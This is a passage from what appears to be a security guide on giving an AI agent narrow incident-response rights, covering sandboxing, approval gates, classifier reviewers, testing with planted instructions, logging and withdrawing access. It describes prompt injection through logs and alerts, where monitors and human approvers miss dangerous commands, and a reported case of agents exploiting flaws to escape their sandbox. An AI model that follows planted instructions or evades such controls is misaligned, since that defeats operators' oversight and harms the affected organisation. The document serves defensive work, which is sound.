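Sandboxes suit coding because the agent can change a copy and a person can review it before anyone uses it. Much of incident response requires changing the affected machine itself. Stopping a process in a virtual machine, for example, has no effect on malware running on a laptop. A script in a sandbox on the laptop can stop the malware only if the sandbox lets it touch other processes, and then the sandbox won't protect the laptop if the agent chooses the wrong process.

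The usual solution is to separate analysis from action. A company copies suspicious files to a disposable machine for analysis and allows the agent to take only narrow typed actions on the endpoint. A typed action has one fixed effect and accepts only typed parameters, such as a machine's identifier.

Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists several actions that Defender already offers, including isolating a machine, collecting an investigation package and quarantining a file. According to Microsoft's *Stop and quarantine file API*, the body of a quarantine request contains only the file's hash and a comment. The function also doesn't work on files signed by Microsoft, so an agent that mistakes part of Windows for malware can't use it to delete that part.

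Isolation has its own permission, and Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* integration needs only that permission to isolate a machine. Live response is much broader, and a single permission covers every command listed in Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device*. A company that wants its agent to isolate laptops therefore has no reason to give it live response.

A typed action can still do a lot of damage if an agent repeats it. Microsoft's *Isolate machine API* allows 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. At that rate, a faulty agent could disconnect 1,500 of the invented company's 2,000 endpoints in 15 minutes, so the company needs its own, much lower cap.

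Isolation is also not always easy to reverse. An isolated laptop stays connected to Defender, so an analyst can normally release it at any time. But Microsoft warns that machines that use web proxies might not recover, and that isolating a server running Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine on it. If a laptop is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. Limiting the agent's permission to request isolation to five minutes doesn't cancel a request that is already waiting.

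The response can still be fast when the analysis runs elsewhere. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender automatically isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The system took 102 seconds to reach a decision and 26 to isolate the computer. This is one favourable case that the vendor selected. Microsoft also states that the system isolates a machine only at a confidence level that is right 99% of the time, which would still mean one mistaken isolation in every hundred.

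### The laptop example

When the alert about the suspicious script arrives, the fixed rule copies the script and an investigation package to storage. On Windows, the package includes running processes, network connections, scheduled tasks and the security event log. Microsoft warns that collection might fail if the laptop has a low battery or a metered connection. If collection fails, the precondition for stopping the process isn't met, and the actor should refer the alert to an analyst.

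The company starts a new virtual machine for this alert on a separate server. The machine has no company credentials and no connection to the internet or the internal network. The reader, which could previously only read the stored copies, can now run analysis tools on them and even run the suspicious script. It can therefore execute arbitrary code, but the machine holds almost nothing of value except the evidence.

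Suppose the planted log entry leads the reader to run the intruder's "repair" script in the sandbox. The script can damage the sandbox, but it can't reach the laptop or the intruder's server. Its output can still contain more planted text, so the reader's conclusions should leave only through the fixed form. The company deletes the sandbox once the form is complete. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a reused one can carry material from one case into the next.

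If a script does nothing harmful in a test run, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless. Some malware checks whether it is in a virtual machine and does nothing if it is. The file in the QNET attack downloaded its harmful second part from the internet. On a machine with no connection, the download would have failed, but the attempt to connect would still have been a useful clue.

Isolating the laptop is then a single typed action. Stopping the process is harder. If the suspicious script is in PowerShell, the running program is PowerShell itself, which Microsoft signs, so the quarantine function would not act on it. The grant's vetted script can stop the process, but the actor then needs a credential with the broad live response permission. This risk is tolerable because the actor contains no model and can keep the credential away from the analysis machine.

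A company that is just starting could skip this step and only isolate the laptop. The malware could keep deleting or encrypting local files until an analyst stopped it, but it could no longer spread or communicate with the intruder. In exchange, no part of the automated system would need live response.

### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Sandboxes can have vulnerabilities, like other software. Anthropic received several vulnerability reports about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 and has fixed the flaws. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more worrying. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of their sandbox and onto the internet. An agent with strong hacking skills may therefore get through more than one barrier.

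Layered isolation makes an escape harder and less rewarding. If a process sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls only that virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host. If the host is a disposable server with no credentials, and a firewall on a different device blocks its traffic, an attacker who reaches it gains little.

Layered isolation works only if one flaw can't defeat several layers at once. Firewall rules inside a virtual machine stop protecting anything when an attacker takes control of that machine. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic counts two that would survive such a takeover, because something outside the machine enforces them.

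Anthropic also found that established components such as hypervisors and system-call filters held up, while the code it had written around them failed. A security team should therefore build its isolation from widely used components, keep its own code small and install patches quickly.

Many agents run without a sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one. An agent can also run unsandboxed by accident. Anthropic explains that if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands anyway. Administrators can change a setting so that Claude Code won't run without the sandbox, and they should do so on unattended machines, where nobody will read the warning.

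## Deciding which actions need approval

Some actions, such as isolating a laptop, have to happen on the real machine, where a sandbox can't contain a mistake. A company can have a person approve these actions before they run. The approver may have information the software lacks, for example that a suspicious-looking script is part of planned maintenance.

Approval can only stop an action that somebody has to request. An agent that wrongly dismisses an alert requests nothing, so no approver sees the mistake. Approval also can't reverse what the agent has already done. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive customer records and drafts an external message. A person can stop the message, but the agent has already read the records and may disclose them another way.

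### Three thousand requests a day

If the invented company's agent runs 15 commands for each of the 200 daily alerts, and a person spends ten seconds approving each command, the 3,000 approvals would take 8 hours and 20 minutes a day. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command but not to check the agent's reason for running it. At two minutes each, the approvals would take 100 hours a day, twice as long as analysts would need to handle the alerts themselves.

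Only 10 alerts a day need action. If a reviewer had to approve each of the 15 commands per alert separately, they would handle 150 requests a day, which takes 25 minutes at ten seconds each. It would be better to make one decision per alert. Ten decisions at five minutes each would take 50 minutes, but the reviewer would have time to look at the evidence for each one.

Nobody knows in advance which ten alerts need action, so the agent has to propose them. If it also wrongly proposes action on 5% of the other 190, the approver receives about 20 requests a day, which is still less than two hours' work. The agent does everything else without approval, so its permissions for that work have to be narrow.

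A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. All but 720 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. At that rate, the invented company's 3,000 commands would produce 216 requests, although incident response would probably cross the sandbox's boundary more often than coding does. If too many routine actions need review, the paper recommends adjusting the boundary before making the reviewer more lenient.

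### How carefully people approve

People who approve many similar requests tend to stop reading them closely (habituation). They may also trust a machine's suggestion without checking it (automation bias). Either can lead an approver to accept a dangerous request.

The best public measurements of user approvals come from Claude Code, where Anthropic makes users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Although they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, the difference suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

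Anthropic measured attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An analyst who approved a request every ten seconds would reach 50 prompts in just over eight minutes.

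The testers weren't risking anything of their own, so people may be more careful with their own machines. Anthropic was also preparing to replace manual approval as the default, which gave it an interest in the result. But the failure rate is so high that real users could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands.

These figures may not apply to a SOC. Analysts expect attacks, which may make them more careful, but they would be approving changes to other people's machines and might not notice a mistake quickly. A company can test its own approvers the same way, by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the system will never execute.

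Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn approval off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice lets the agent run arbitrary code.

### Approval by a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model make most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version in Claude Code. Ordinary code allows edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. Shell commands and other riskier actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Its quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the actions the first pass flagged.

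The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls so that text planted in a file or web page can't reach the classifier. It also removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

The classifier then judges whether the user authorised the action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up" a project's old branches (separate lines of work on the code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. The agent can look for a safer approach after a block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

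In Codex's auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve requests for things the sandbox doesn't allow, such as a network connection. This reviewer sees the main agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, and it can run read-only checks. This lets it check the reason for a request, but can also expose it to an attacker's text. Claude Code's classifier avoids much of that exposure but has less information about where an action's target came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a query or invented it.

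The two companies publish these error rates:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
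| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | Approved 99.1% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% for three types of attack, 9.8% for all types |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, because the actions came from real sessions. It represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

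The quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of the same actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At 3,000 commands a day, that would mean 255 unnecessary blocks, compared with 12 for the full system. The stricter setting would be practical for a SOC agent that makes only 20 requests a day.

In the experiment with testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Having these testers glance at every command the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little, reducing the misses from 116 to 110.

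Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Prompt injection tests show little about how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models tested resisted almost all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attack attempts against each model. Against three Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without Codex's auto-review and 5.83% succeeded with it, so auto-review seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

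Other tests have produced much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions in a test of 128 infrastructure tasks. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the classifier didn't review and so couldn't catch. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work.

SOC agents pose another problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages. When an alert starts the agent automatically, no user has said what they want. If the harness presents the alert as a user message, any text an attacker put in the alert will look to the classifier like an instruction from the user. The company would need to write a fixed statement of what the agent may do for each type of alert, and keep the alert's free text separate.

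Testers have got dangerous commands past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers, as AI Now did in its Friendly Fire demonstration. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI describes auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee". A classifier is therefore useful as an extra check on actions that fixed rules already allow, but it doesn't justify giving the agent broader rights.

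### Whether human oversight is enough

The AI Now Institute expects people in a hurry to approve whatever an agent proposes, so it concludes that human oversight is not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite. They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, especially where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also advise holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. That rule would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs if the reviewer had checked the request carefully.

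AI Now offers no measurements for its argument, but Anthropic's experiment strongly supports it when prompts are frequent. A company that counts on an analyst to catch one bad command among 3,000 has very little protection. The argument is weaker when an approver makes ten or twenty decisions a day and has several minutes for each.

The agencies are right that some actions need approval from someone other than the agent, and that the system's designers or operators must decide which ones. An agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. But requiring approval only helps if the company keeps requests few enough for people to consider them properly.

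The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person also approve high-stakes ones. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

### Three levels of approval

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate when an attacker can influence what the agent reads. The invented company could instead sort actions by whether it can undo them, how many machines they affect, and how sensitive those machines and their data are.

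| Level | Can the company undo it? | Machines | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Yes, quickly, or nothing changes | One | An ordinary laptop, with any copied data kept in the company's own storage |
| One approver | Only partly | Two to five | A server, or the laptop of an executive or administrator |
| Two approvers | No, or the effect is uncertain | More than five | Audit logs, security settings or systems the whole company relies on |

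The strictest answer determines the level. An action the company can easily undo still needs two approvers if it affects 50 machines. The gate should add up the machines in related requests. Otherwise, 50 separate requests to run the same script would each be treated as affecting only one machine.

Collecting evidence from an ordinary laptop can be automatic, because it follows a fixed rule, copies a known set of files and leaves the laptop unchanged. On an executive's laptop, the copies may contain confidential plans, so one person should approve the collection.

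Stopping a process needs one approver. Someone can usually restart the program, but that won't recover unsaved work or the contents of the program's memory, which may have been evidence.

Isolating an ordinary laptop meets the conditions for automatic action, because an analyst can usually reconnect it. OpenAI's advice on automated containment would allow this, but the Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for actions that change a system's state. A reasonable compromise is to require one approver during a trial, then automate isolation for ordinary laptops if the agent's recommendations prove reliable.

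Automatic isolation also gives the approver more time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to stop the process, although the malware could still damage local files in the meantime.

Running a new script on many machines needs two approvers, because nobody can be sure what the script will do and a mistake could affect the whole company. The laptop grant doesn't allow this, so the case would arise only if an analyst used an agent to write a script for wider use. The approvers should first see the results from a test machine and then from a small group of real ones.

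A second approver doesn't compensate for inattention. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests and their decisions are independent, together they catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). If each catches 80%, together they catch 96%. In practice, the second person may assume the first has checked everything, so each should decide without seeing the other's answer. Neither should be the person who requested the action.

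The company also has to decide what happens when nobody responds to a request. Requests to stop a process or run a script should expire. For an ordinary laptop, the company might let the agent isolate the machine after five minutes, since waiting could allow an intruder to spread. This exception shouldn't cover servers, because the agent would sometimes isolate machines without approval.

### What an approver needs to see

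An approver needs to know the exact action, its target, the evidence for it and where that evidence came from. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of only the name of a familiar service. "Run response script" is too vague to approve. For the laptop in the example, LT-0417, a request to stop the process might look like this:

| Item | What the approver sees | Source |
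|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop process 4312, which started at 10:14 | The tool call |
| Target | LT-0417, a laptop in the finance department | The EDR sensor and the company's device list |
| Effect | The program closes and loses any unsaved work | Text the company wrote for this action |
| Evidence for stopping it | PowerShell ran an unknown script and contacted an unfamiliar address | The EDR sensor |
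| Evidence against | A log entry blames a backup fault | The laptop's application log, which an intruder could have written to |

The last row shows the approver that the harmless explanation came from a source an intruder could control. Even the sensor's record can include text the intruder wrote, such as a command line. The form should display such text without formatting or links, so the intruder can't make it look like part of the form.

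Ordinary code should fill in the action, target and sources in an approval request. The agent's explanation should be labelled separately, because it may repeat an attacker's claims. Anthropic hides such explanations from its classifier for a similar reason. A human reviewer may need the explanation to understand an unfamiliar case, but should look at the evidence first.

The approval must cover only the action on the form. Similarly, when a user overrides a refusal in OpenAI's Codex, the override covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. At the invented company, the gate should require a new approval if the process, the machine or the script's hash changes. The actor's five-minute permission should start when the approver agrees, or it may expire while the request is still waiting.

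## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing the permission

The laptop grant is still only a written plan. Before connecting the agent to real machines, the company needs to find out how often planted text misleads the reader (the model that examines the evidence) and whether the other controls still work when it does.

### Planting harmless instructions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production. The example company with 2,000 endpoints could build a small copy of its environment with a few spare laptops and a separate test console. The agent should have the same model, harness, tools and instructions as in the planned deployment, but its credentials should work only on the test machines.

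The testers plant text in every input channel on the company's list. For the laptop alert there are at least six: the recorded command line, file names, the application log, usernames in the security event log, the suspicious script and the output of the analysis tools. The text is an instruction to do something harmless and easy to recognise, such as isolating a decoy laptop that exists only in the test. If the text in each channel names a different decoy, the testers can see which channel's instruction the agent followed.

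OpenAI advises hiding the instructions in otherwise useful material, because a log that contains only a strange instruction is too easy a test. Some of the planted text should make false claims instead of giving instructions, because several models that resisted instructions acted on false claims.

The testers should count unauthorised tool calls rather than judge the model by what it writes, because it can describe a program as malicious and still run it, or repeat a planted instruction in a summary without acting on it. The reader in the laptop grant can affect endpoints only through its form, so a wrong verdict or action on the form also counts as a failure. The testers also need to run each case without the planted text. If the reader makes the same mistake both times, the planted text probably didn't cause it.

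OpenAI distinguishes unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised effects that occurred, and the testers should record both. For example, if the reader enters the decoy's alert number and the gate refuses the isolation, they should record that the model failed even though the gate worked.

The gate also needs its own tests, which don't involve a model. Testers send it separate requests that name the wrong machine, use an expired grant, contain an altered script or ask for a sixteenth isolation in one day. One test per rule is usually enough until somebody changes the code. The exception is the daily cap, which testers should check by sending many requests at once because the result can depend on timing.

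### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the company runs 300 tests and the reader never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean tests, the failure rate is below about 1%.

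If attacks succeed 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success. The company would need about 3,500 clean tests to show that this chance is below 5%. The true success rate may be far lower than 1%, but 300 tests are too few to show it.

The tests also have to be independent. Running ten planted texts 30 times each may show little more than how the model responds to those ten texts. If the outcome depended entirely on the text, the 300 runs would give only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26% instead of 1%.

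A pooled result can also hide a weak channel, and an attacker can choose whichever channel works best. If the 300 tests cover six channels equally, each channel gets 50, and 50 clean tests show only that that channel's failure rate is below about 6%.

One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. After fixing the problem, the team needs new texts for the retest, because the original ones are no longer a fair test of a system adjusted to pass them.

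Even a properly calculated bound is optimistic, because a real attacker can adapt the text until it works, as AI Now did for Friendly Fire. The company should also give a skilled tester several days and full knowledge of the setup. If the tester succeeds once, the company knows that a working attack exists, but not how often attackers would find it.

The Five Eyes guidance also warns that small differences in wording can change test results, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The test laptops should therefore have ordinary names and files, and the planted alerts should look like the company's real ones.

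### A record of every action

Once the agent works on real alerts, the company needs a record that connects what the model read to what happened on the laptop. OpenAI's minimum includes who started the task, the agent's identity, the relevant context, the action, any approval and the effect. For the isolation of LT-0417, the laptop in the example, the record could look like this:

| Part | Example | Source of the entry |
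|---|---|---|
| Request | The alert's number and type, and the version of the grant that applied | EDR console |
| Inputs read | Hashes of the alert, the suspicious script and the log entries | Harness |
| Tool call | Isolate LT-0417, requested at 10:22 and allowed by the gate | Gate |
| Identity | The actor's own account, and the approver's name if there was one | Console and approval system |
| Process started | For a script, each process with its parent and account | Sensor on the laptop |
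| Result | Laptop isolated at 10:23 | Console |

Every log entry for a task should carry the same task number. Without it, an investigator would have to match entries from several systems by timestamp, which is unreliable when an agent handles several alerts at once.

An investigator needs the agent's inputs to find planted text, but they are easy to leave out of the record because they take up the most space. They may also contain passwords and private documents. OpenAI recommends keeping references to such material and limiting who can see the content. A company that runs agents can store each file once, under tight access rules, and put only its hash in the record.

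The agent must not be able to change the logs. The Five Eyes guidance recommends isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs. The harness can send log entries to a separate server where it can add entries but not edit or delete them.

The harness's log entries can be false or incomplete. An attacker who takes over the harness can send false entries. The harness also logs only the command it starts, not the programs that command goes on to start. Sysdig, which sells monitoring for agents, reports about seven processes at the kernel level for every action in an agent's own log. The figure comes from early use of Sysdig's product, and the ratio will vary with the task, but it shows how much a harness's log can leave out. The company using the agent should compare that log with the operating system's record and investigate differences.

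The company deletes the analysis machine after each alert, so the server that hosts it has to copy out the process record first.

### Why an EDR sensor may see nothing wrong

EDR sensors look for signs such as known malware, unfamiliar programs and suspicious chains of processes. A hijacked agent may produce none of these. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, pisinger explains that the process may be an approved agent and the tool it calls may be PowerShell or Git, a common program for managing code. The sensor can record the command, but usually not the text that led the agent to run it. A command that reads a settings file looks the same whether the user requested it or a malicious web page triggered it.

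DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* describes intrusions that the security company Elastic investigated between April and September 2026. Attackers ran commands through Claude Code on Windows and the ChatGPT desktop app on macOS. In one case, a command read an internal document about infrastructure before extracting saved passwords. A security team that trusts approved applications may miss such attacks, but treating every unusual action by an AI application as an attack may produce too many alerts.

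Vendors are responding by inspecting the agent loop. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender's runtime protection for local agents checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Defender detects the injection in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the device.

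Defender can inspect these points only if the agent's developer has provided hooks there. The preview supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI on Windows, and Microsoft said support for OpenClaw and OpenAI Codex would follow. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a further extension of this protection for local agents on Windows. Defender would probably not cover a SOC agent whose harness the company wrote itself, so the company would have to build similar checks into that harness.

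Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which raises alerts without blocking anything. The team reviews the alerts from a few devices for one or two weeks, extends audit mode to more devices, and switches to blocking once the alerts prove accurate.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't give a detection rate. When pisinger examined the feature on a working machine, the Copilot hook started Defender's scanner with a 12-second time limit and did nothing if it couldn't find the scanner. pisinger didn't test any attacks, so the examination doesn't show how many Defender would catch. Since a Microsoft filter missed nearly all of Shah's malicious log entries, the company deploying the agent should plant its own test attacks with Defender switched on, and check whether the agent keeps running when the scanner is unavailable.

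### Signs of trouble

Because the laptop grant is so narrow, the company can define normal behaviour more precisely than it could for a general coding agent.

An **unexpected target** is the clearest sign. The actor should only request the laptop named in the alert, so a single request for another machine justifies an investigation, even though the gate refuses it. The blocked request did no harm, but the text that caused it may also be on other laptops. The Five Eyes guidance prioritizes reviewing incidents in which a guardrail was triggered.

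A **new child process** is a program that another program starts for the first time. The vetted script for stopping a process should start the same few programs each time. If it starts a command shell or a download tool, somebody may have changed the script or found a way to misuse its parameters.

**Outbound connections** from the actor's server are suspicious if they go anywhere other than the EDR console or the log server. Connections from the analysis machine are harder to interpret, because the malware under examination may be attempting them.

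The company has to judge a **sudden rise in actions** against the agent's own history, because agents normally work faster than people. If the agent requests an average of ten isolations a day, and the alerts are independent and evenly spread, it would exceed the company's cap of 15 by chance on about one day in 20. Four or more requests within the same clock hour would happen by chance only about once every six or seven weeks. The hourly count would therefore be the better alarm, although a real company would have to adjust it for busy hours.

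None of these signs would reveal that planted text had persuaded the agent to dismiss genuine alerts. To detect that, the company should watch for an unusual fall in the agent's actions. If the agent averages ten isolation requests a day, a day with none would occur by chance about once in 22,000 days. A smaller fall is much harder to notice, so analysts still need to recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

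### Stopping the agent

Switching off the model prevents the next tool call but does nothing about earlier ones. Once the harness has passed on a command and the laptop has started a script, the script is an ordinary process. It doesn't need the model, and it can keep deleting files or starting other programs after the agent has gone. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave its credentials valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Responders therefore have to do both, preferably in this order:

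1. **Revoke the credentials.** Disable the agent's account and cancel the tokens it has already received. If the team closes the sessions first, the agent, or an attacker who has copied its key, can open new ones.
2. **End the sessions.** Close any live response sessions and stop the harness, which should save the model's context for the investigation.
3. **Halt queued actions.** Cancel commands waiting for offline machines, pending approvals, and isolation requests that the console would otherwise keep retrying.
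4. **Isolate the affected machines.** This cuts a script's network connections but doesn't end the script, so an analyst also has to stop its processes and remove any programs it scheduled.
5. **Restore.** Undo the agent's changes and reconnect machines only after checking them.

Analysts need their own accounts to withdraw the agent's permission. If they share the agent's key, revoking it locks them out of the console they need for the remaining steps. They should also revoke only the access that the incident affects. For example, if a fault involves only the agent that runs commands, the agent that reads alerts can keep sorting them.

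Recovery takes longest when the agent has made bad decisions without changing anything. Suppose planted text causes the agent to start wrongly dismissing some alerts on a Monday morning, and the team notices on Thursday morning. The agent will have dismissed about 570 alerts in that time, and rechecking them at 15 minutes each would take more than 140 hours. If the record includes the agent's inputs, analysts can search for the planted text and start with the alerts that contain it.

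The team should also change any passwords in the evidence the agent read, and delete any notes the agent saved for later sessions. The Five Eyes guidance recommends keeping earlier versions of the agent so the company can return to one that worked. But an older version may be vulnerable to the same text, so the team should test it before switching it on.

Before a company gives an agent broad autonomy, OpenAI recommends practising the response, including a drill in which the agent tries to transfer sensitive data. The company should time each step. DQ Channels reports that in 27 cases of password-stealing malware that Elastic confirmed, attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after the infection. If the company needs half an hour to find the person who can disable the agent's account, an attacker may already have used whatever the agent leaked.

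### Widening the grant

The Five Eyes guidance recommends phased deployment, with continued testing to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access. The company should write down the conditions for each stage in advance, because it's easy to lower the standard once people rely on the agent.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Everything in the grant, on test machines | 300 varied tests without an unauthorised action or form, correct refusals by the gate, and a successful stopping drill |
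| Silent trial | Read real alerts and fill in the form, with the actor switched off | Missed and mistaken recommendations within limits the company has set |
| Approved isolation | Request isolation of ordinary laptops, with one approver | A month with mistaken requests on fewer than 0.5% of harmless alerts |
| Automatic isolation | Isolate ordinary laptops within the caps | No automatic expansion to servers or executives' laptops |

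In the silent trial, analysts handle every alert as they did before and compare their decisions with the agent's. The trial saves no work, but the agent's mistakes do no harm. Four weeks would produce 5,600 alerts, but only about 280 would need action, and the agent can wrongly dismiss only those. If it missed none, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1.1%. With 3,650 genuine alerts a year, that could still mean as many as 39 missed intrusions a year.

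The company would learn about mistaken isolations much faster, because it has 190 harmless alerts a day. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly proposed action on 5% of them, which is nine or ten a day. An approver can reject those requests, but without one the agent would disconnect that many healthy laptops a day and regularly exceed the cap. The 0.5% condition limits mistaken isolations to about one a day.

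It's better to add more machines to the pilot before removing the human approver. A pilot on 100 of the 2,000 endpoints would produce a genuine alert only about every two days, so collecting 300 would take about 600 days. With a person approving each isolation, the company can include all its ordinary laptops and collect that many alerts in a month.

The company should let the agent stop processes only at a later stage, and only if isolation alone has left malware time to do serious local damage. Even then, an approver should still have to authorize the action.

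Earlier test results may not apply after a change. OpenAI advises reviewing a deployment when it gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. The agent should also go back to the test copy when it gets a new model version, because 300 clean tests of the old model are only weak evidence about the new one. Retesting needn't take long if the tests run automatically.

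### Withdrawing it

Many companies have no automatic way to stop an agent that exceeds its task. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent that exceeds its task, while 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action and 24% said they just log it.

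The company has options between logging the problem and shutting everything down. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) describes a Microsoft system, announced in October 2026, that changes an agent's rights as its measured risk changes. The system can let the agent keep reading data but block writing, limit which resources it can reach, or require approval for important actions. At higher risk, it can isolate the agent's environment or stop the agent. Microsoft also plans "Guardian Agents" that investigate other agents and recommend or carry out such restrictions under policies people have set. These guardians may have to read the same hostile text as the agents they supervise, so fixed rules should handle the clearest cases.

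For the laptop grant, the rules could be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The gate refuses a request for the wrong machine | Stop work on that alert and send it to an analyst |
| The same thing happens on a second alert within a day | Switch off the actor and search stored inputs for shared text |
| An unauthorised action completes | Revoke the actor's credential and follow the full stopping order |
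| Sampling finds a dismissal that planted text caused | Suspend the reader and recheck its recent dismissals |
| Action records are missing or don't match the sensor's | Switch off the actor until the team can explain the difference |
| The model, harness or a tool changes without a retest | Return to the test copy |

Code should apply the first response in each row immediately. A person should decide when to restore the permission, after the team has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the tests with new planted texts.

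The company also has to be able to manage without the agent. Its four analysts already can't review every alert by hand. If the company cuts staff because the agent is doing well, it will be under pressure to keep the agent running after a serious failure. It should keep enough trained analysts, or a contract with an outside team, to cover the most serious alerts while the agent is suspended.

The grant should expire every three months unless somebody renews it. The owner would have to show which rights the agent used, what went wrong, and whether the agent still saves more time than its approvals, sampling and tests take. Rights the agent hasn't used in that period should be removed first.
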